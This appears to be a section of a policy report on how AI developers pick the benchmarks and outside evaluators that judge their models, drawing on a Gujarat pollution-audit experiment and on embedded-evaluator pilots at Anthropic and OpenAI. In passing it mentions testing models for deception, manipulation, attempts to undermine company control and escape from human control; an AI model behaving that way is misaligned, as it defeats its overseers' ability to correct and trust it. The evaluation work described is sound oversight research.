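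The test was also designed to find benchmarks that flatter models in general, so it could miss developers each picking a different benchmark that favours their own model. Suppose eight developers each report a different benchmark, on which their own model does 8 points better than on the other seven. Across all eight benchmarks, each model's average advantage is only 1 point, but each developer overstates its model by 8 points compared with the benchmarks it leaves out. This kind of selection is quite possible, given how many benchmarks only one developer uses.

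The test would also miss some flattering set-ups. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and used the same set-up for each model. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it removes any advantage a developer gained by choosing its own harness.

Together, the two studies are good evidence against large and widespread exaggeration. They provide much less evidence about the small advantages that separate close competitors, where the department most needs help.

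### Whether developers vary the difficulty as the theory predicts

In the game that Banerjee and colleagues solved, competing firms choose tests of widely varying difficulty. Developers' announcements also include a variety of benchmarks, but these may not vary in difficulty, because Baack and colleagues recorded only which benchmarks developers used and not how hard they were. Two mathematics competitions with different names can be equally difficult, and so can benchmarks on different subjects.

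Measuring difficulty as the theory defines it requires choosing a pass mark and counting how many models miss it. ARC Prize's table of results from June to November 2026 has 19 entries with scores on all three generations of its benchmark. The next table shows how many of these entries would fail at each of two pass marks.

| Benchmark | Fail with a pass mark of 90% | Difficulty | Fail with a pass mark of 50% | Difficulty |
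|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5 of 19 | 0.26 | 0 of 19 | 0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 19 | 0.58 | 0 of 19 | 0 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 13 of 19 | 0.68 | 12 of 19 | 0.63 |

The entries are not a random sample of products, so these figures only illustrate the method. Still, they show that a benchmark's difficulty depends on the pass mark. Developers usually publish a score without one, and a department that cares whether a product reaches 50 per cent would learn nothing about these 19 entries from the two older benchmarks.

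The harness affects difficulty too. Six entries reach 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but three of them (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2) score below 80 per cent on the standard harness. If the table listed their standard scores, at least 16 of the 19 entries would fail and the difficulty would rise to 0.84 or more. Choosing the adapted harness is therefore like choosing an easier test. The principal in the theory can allow for that because it knows how hard each test is, but a department can do so only if it knows which harness the developer used.

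Some of the evidence goes against the theory's prediction. Nearly half the announcements included AIME 2025, but firms in the model's equilibrium would almost never take the same test. Developers may include a popular benchmark because buyers would be suspicious if it were missing. Developers also tend to report several benchmarks at once, whereas a firm in the model takes only one test.

Other evidence fits the theory but has simpler explanations. During 2025, developers' announcements gradually shifted from mathematics, coding and general reasoning toward tasks for AI agents. This could reflect the advantage of choosing a slightly harder test than a rival. But developers would also drop a benchmark once every leading model did well on it, even if they ignored their rivals' choices, and many wanted to sell agents anyway.

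Developers often know their scores when they write an announcement, so the models in which firms can hide results probably describe developers better than Banerjee and colleagues' game does. To test those models directly, researchers would need a record of every benchmark, harness and version a developer tried, including those it did not publish.

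## Who chooses the tests and the evaluators

A developer can influence a published result by choosing the test or by choosing who runs it. Banerjee and colleagues study only the choice of test, because every result in their model is reported honestly. In Gujarat, India, state rules fixed what auditors had to measure at industrial plants, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

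From 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. An auditor visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's air and water. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

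Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed the new system while the other 240 kept the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, nearly twice the average price that plants reported paying under the old system. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

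Late in the second year, the colleges re-checked plants in both groups. Under the old system, 56 per cent of the re-check readings were within the legal limits, but auditors had reported almost 85 per cent as within them. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the re-checks, 19 per cent of plants were in that range and 59 per cent were over the limit.

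The new system cut false reports of compliance from about 29 per cent of readings to about 5 per cent, though auditors still reported more plants just below the particle limit than the re-checks found. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading under the new one.

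Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the effect is partly due to a few very high readings among plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

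The experiment does not show what random assignment would achieve alone, because the payment and the re-checks changed too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the audit. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win an auditor more business, and if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit, auditors would have reason to skip measurements. When auditors under the new system began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers introduced it for all of these auditors at once.

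### What a lenient evaluator costs the principal

Auditors reported about 65 per cent of the readings over the limit as within it under the old system, and about 14 per cent under the new one. Both figures assume that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it.

Suppose the evaluators of AI models are equally lenient and turn a fail into a pass with probability p, however bad the model is. The department knows p and gives both models the median test. Half the time, one model is good enough to pass and the other is not. An honest evaluator would then show the department which is better, but a lenient one passes both with probability p, and the department has to choose at random. The probability of choosing the worse model is therefore ¼ + p/4.

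If the department assigns tests at 1/3 and 2/3 instead, the error is 1/6 + p(4 − p)/9.

| Share of fails reported as passes | Error with the median test for both | Error with tests at 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 17% |
| 14% | 28% | 23% |
| 65% | 41% | 41% |

If the evaluators are as lenient as the old auditors, the department gains almost nothing by assigning the better pair of tests. It would do far better to let the developers choose their own tests and require honest evaluators, which gives an error of about 23 per cent.

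These figures assume that both evaluators are equally lenient. If only one developer finds an evaluator who hides 65 per cent of fails, and the department doesn't know, that developer wins 66 per cent of the time when both models take the median test. This gives each developer a reason to look for an evaluator who will give a favourable result, a practice called *auditor shopping*.

Auditor shopping can destroy information even when it deceives nobody. The Gujarat regulator believed the audits that plants paid for were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so its reviews of them were mostly a formality and the audits had little influence on anyone.

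### Who tests frontier models in late 2026

Developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models mostly choose their own outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators who see confidential information usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can strongly influence what these evaluators examine, when, and what they publish.

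In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, though these conditions limit whom it can choose. METR publishes its own conclusions, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

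OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but considers all four organisations credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

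The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will mainly review the tests that OpenAI already uses to look for problems such as deception and manipulation. This gives an outsider a chance to say that the company's tests are weak. But OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may also run some of its own tests, and it will report which requests OpenAI declined.

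Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. The next table compares these two projects with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
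| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited by agreed rules | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions |

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a buyer will see only the public version. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but a department that bought the model in the meantime wouldn't know about it.

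Redactions do less damage when the evaluator can say whether they mattered. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether the findings depended on what it removed, so readers would know if evidence was missing.

That review also shows that an evaluator can qualify the conclusions of the company that gave it access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. One review is not enough to tell how often evaluators hold back criticism to keep their access. Even an evaluator that takes no payment could lose future access. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but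 it hopes to return in 2027 for a fuller assessment, and the two organizations have not settled the details.

### What public rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also leaves developers to appoint their evaluators. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm, in addition to testing the models themselves. A company can go without outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. But the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, by evaluating such a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so.

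Government institutes also test models, but they have relied on the developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the US and British institutes as voluntary. Under such an agreement, an institute can use its own tests, but it needs the developer's consent to run them on an unreleased model.

Congress is considering stronger powers for the government. In early December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals, none of which had become law. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would no longer choose all the evaluators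 who see their confidential work. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

### Preventing auditor shopping

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of private auditors who would check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. They recommend standard terms for every audit to prevent auditor shopping, in which a developer favours an auditor who accepts less access or allows more redactions. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the companies, and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting their new jobs.

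Standard terms would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor. Gujarat already had a fixed report format and a rule that no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and its auditors still misreported. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want a body with the power to revoke auditors' accreditation, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Paying them from a central pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be one way, but the experiment doesn't show who should fund the pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

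Under the proposal, auditors would also define their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming results on tests the company had picked. Companies could correct factual errors in a report, but not influence its conclusions. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they may have an interest in more auditing. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but it doesn't undermine the evidence from other industries that auditors are less reliable when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

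Assigning auditors at random would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat. The experiment there had more willing auditors than it needed, all with the same certification and all measuring the same pollutants by the same methods. AI evaluators are fewer, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. They are also more specialised, so a random draw might assign a team that studies deception to test defences against cyberattacks. A regulator could first decide which skills an audit needed and then draw from the organisations that had them. If only one did, random assignment would be impossible, and re-checks by a second evaluator would matter more.

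Re-checks require a reliable way to measure what is being checked, as when two laboratories test the same waste water and compare their results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is too early to treat evaluation as checking claims. Two honest evaluators might then disagree because they used different methods, and a regulator that paid them for agreement would encourage them to copy each other. Rewards for accuracy would be easier to introduce for ordinary performance tests, because a second evaluator can run the same model on the same questions with the same software.

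### Influence over what benchmarks measure

Even a developer that cannot choose its test or its evaluator may be able to influence the people who design the test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, include this in a model of how benchmarks lose their value. A developer, i, spends effort ℓᵢ on influence, which changes the weight of item j in the benchmark to

ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λℓᵢaᵢⱼ.

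Here ωⱼ⁰ is the item's original weight, aᵢⱼ shows whether the item favours that developer's model, and λ measures how easily outsiders can influence the benchmark's design. The developer's payoff is its reward for the score, minus the costs of improving the model, training it for the benchmark and influencing the benchmark's design.

Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to coding and writing. One model scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing, for an average of 70. Its rival scores 68 and 76, for an average of 72. If the first developer persuades the organisers to raise the weight of coding to 60 per cent, its model scores 72 and the rival's scores 71.2. The first developer's model now ranks higher, even though neither model has changed and every answer is marked honestly.

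A simple cost function shows what determines the size of the change. Moving all the weight from writing to coding would raise the first model's score by 20 points, so a shift of λℓ raises it by 20λℓ. If each point is worth r to the developer and influence costs ½kℓ², its best choice is ℓ = 20rλ/k. The weight of coding then rises by

20rλ²/k.

Doubling the value of a high score doubles this shift. Doubling λ quadruples it, because each unit of effort has twice the effect and so the developer puts in twice as much. This matches Esposito and Zhang's proof that, in general, developers gain more from influence when the stakes are higher and the design is easier to influence.

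The rival would push the benchmark towards writing. But it gains only 8 points from moving all the weight from coding to writing, so it makes 40 per cent as much effort, and the benchmark still tilts towards coding. If two developers' models had equal and opposite strengths, their efforts would cancel out and they would waste their money.

Benchmark designers can have the same effect by choosing items instead of changing the weights. Esposito and Zhang treat this choice as a special case in which each weight is zero or one, and think it is the more common form of influence. Designers decide which abilities to include, which kinds of failure to leave out and when to retire old questions. A developer that funds or advises them may affect any of these decisions.

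Esposito and Zhang's model shows why a developer would want such influence, but they don't measure how much any company has. Not all such influence is harmful. OpenAI was pursuing its own interests when it objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, but it also identified a real difference between the test and the way many customers would use its model.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current test questions secret but publishing who wrote them, how the designers chose them and how the designers check whether developers have already seen them. Outsiders could then notice a change in weights without learning the answers. They also recommend public funding, because a private organisation that builds a good benchmark receives only part of the benefit and so tends to invest too little.

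### Reasons to leave some choice to developers

Developers know their models better than outsiders do, and an assigned test could miss a model's strengths. A department can use this knowledge without giving up control by letting both developers propose tests and running every proposed test on both models. If one developer proposes a coding test and the other a writing test, the department sees four results instead of two, and each developer's test can expose its rival's weaknesses. The department must still decide how much weight to give each test, because a developer could propose several versions of a test that suits its model.

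Some tests are impossible without the developer's help, because an evaluator may need a version of the model without the usual safeguards, or the private reasoning the model writes before it answers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that problems can arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally, so testing only the final version can miss them. Evaluators need a good working relationship with the company to see this earlier work, and that relationship is harder to build if a regulator replaces the evaluators for every audit.

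Good tests are also expensive, and developers can often pay for them more easily than a public body can. Esposito and Zhang report data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. The professionals earned more per hour for this work than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. If the hardest tasks resemble the questions that still distinguish leading models, evaluators will have to pay more for new questions as models improve.

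The need to protect secrets is the strongest reason for a developer to have some control over which evaluators get access. Anthropic says that some safety information could help people with bad intentions and that some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A company forced to admit any evaluator might write less down or withhold its most useful evidence.

Each of these reasons justifies only part of the control developers now have. Expertise is a reason to let a developer suggest tests, but not to let it choose who marks them. The cost of testing is a reason for developers to contribute money, which they could pay into a pool they don't control. Secrecy justifies security checks on evaluators and the removal of dangerous details from reports, but not rejecting an evaluator for being strict or hiding that a redaction affected the conclusions.

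### When the principal has to choose between two models

Most of these audits and agreements concern whether a model or a company is safe enough, a standard that any number of models can meet. A department with one contract to award needs to rank the products. If 95 per cent of products met a safety standard and the department had no other evidence of quality, it would pick the worse of two products 45 per cent of the time, because both would usually pass.

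The case for unequal tests therefore doesn't apply to a safety standard. A regulator that wants to know whether each model reaches a fixed level should test every model at that level. An easier test would pass models that fall short, and a harder one would reject models that meet the standard.

Honest evaluation matters for both purposes, but comparisons also require evaluators to examine both models equally thoroughly. Suppose one model has 12 serious faults and its evaluator can examine a quarter of the places where faults might be. The other model has 6 serious faults and its evaluator can examine everything. On average the first evaluator finds 3 faults and the second finds 6, so even if both report honestly, a department that chose the model with fewer reported faults would tend to buy the worse one.

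Audits are hard to compare when developers negotiate separately with their evaluators, because one team may get six weeks with selected tests while another gets the access of an employee. Brundage and colleagues suggest grading audits by how much confidence they justify, from level 1, the best of current practice, to level 4, at which the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The department could at least tell from the grades that one audit had gone deeper than the other, but not what the shallower one had missed.

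A buyer can ask for more than this because it decides who gets the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules. The department could go further by appointing one evaluator for both bidders and requiring them to give it equal access to the versions the department would receive. One evaluator can cover several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, with the agreement of all four. A shared evaluator could still be too lenient with both bidders, so the department would also need to have some results re-checked, as the researchers did in Gujarat.
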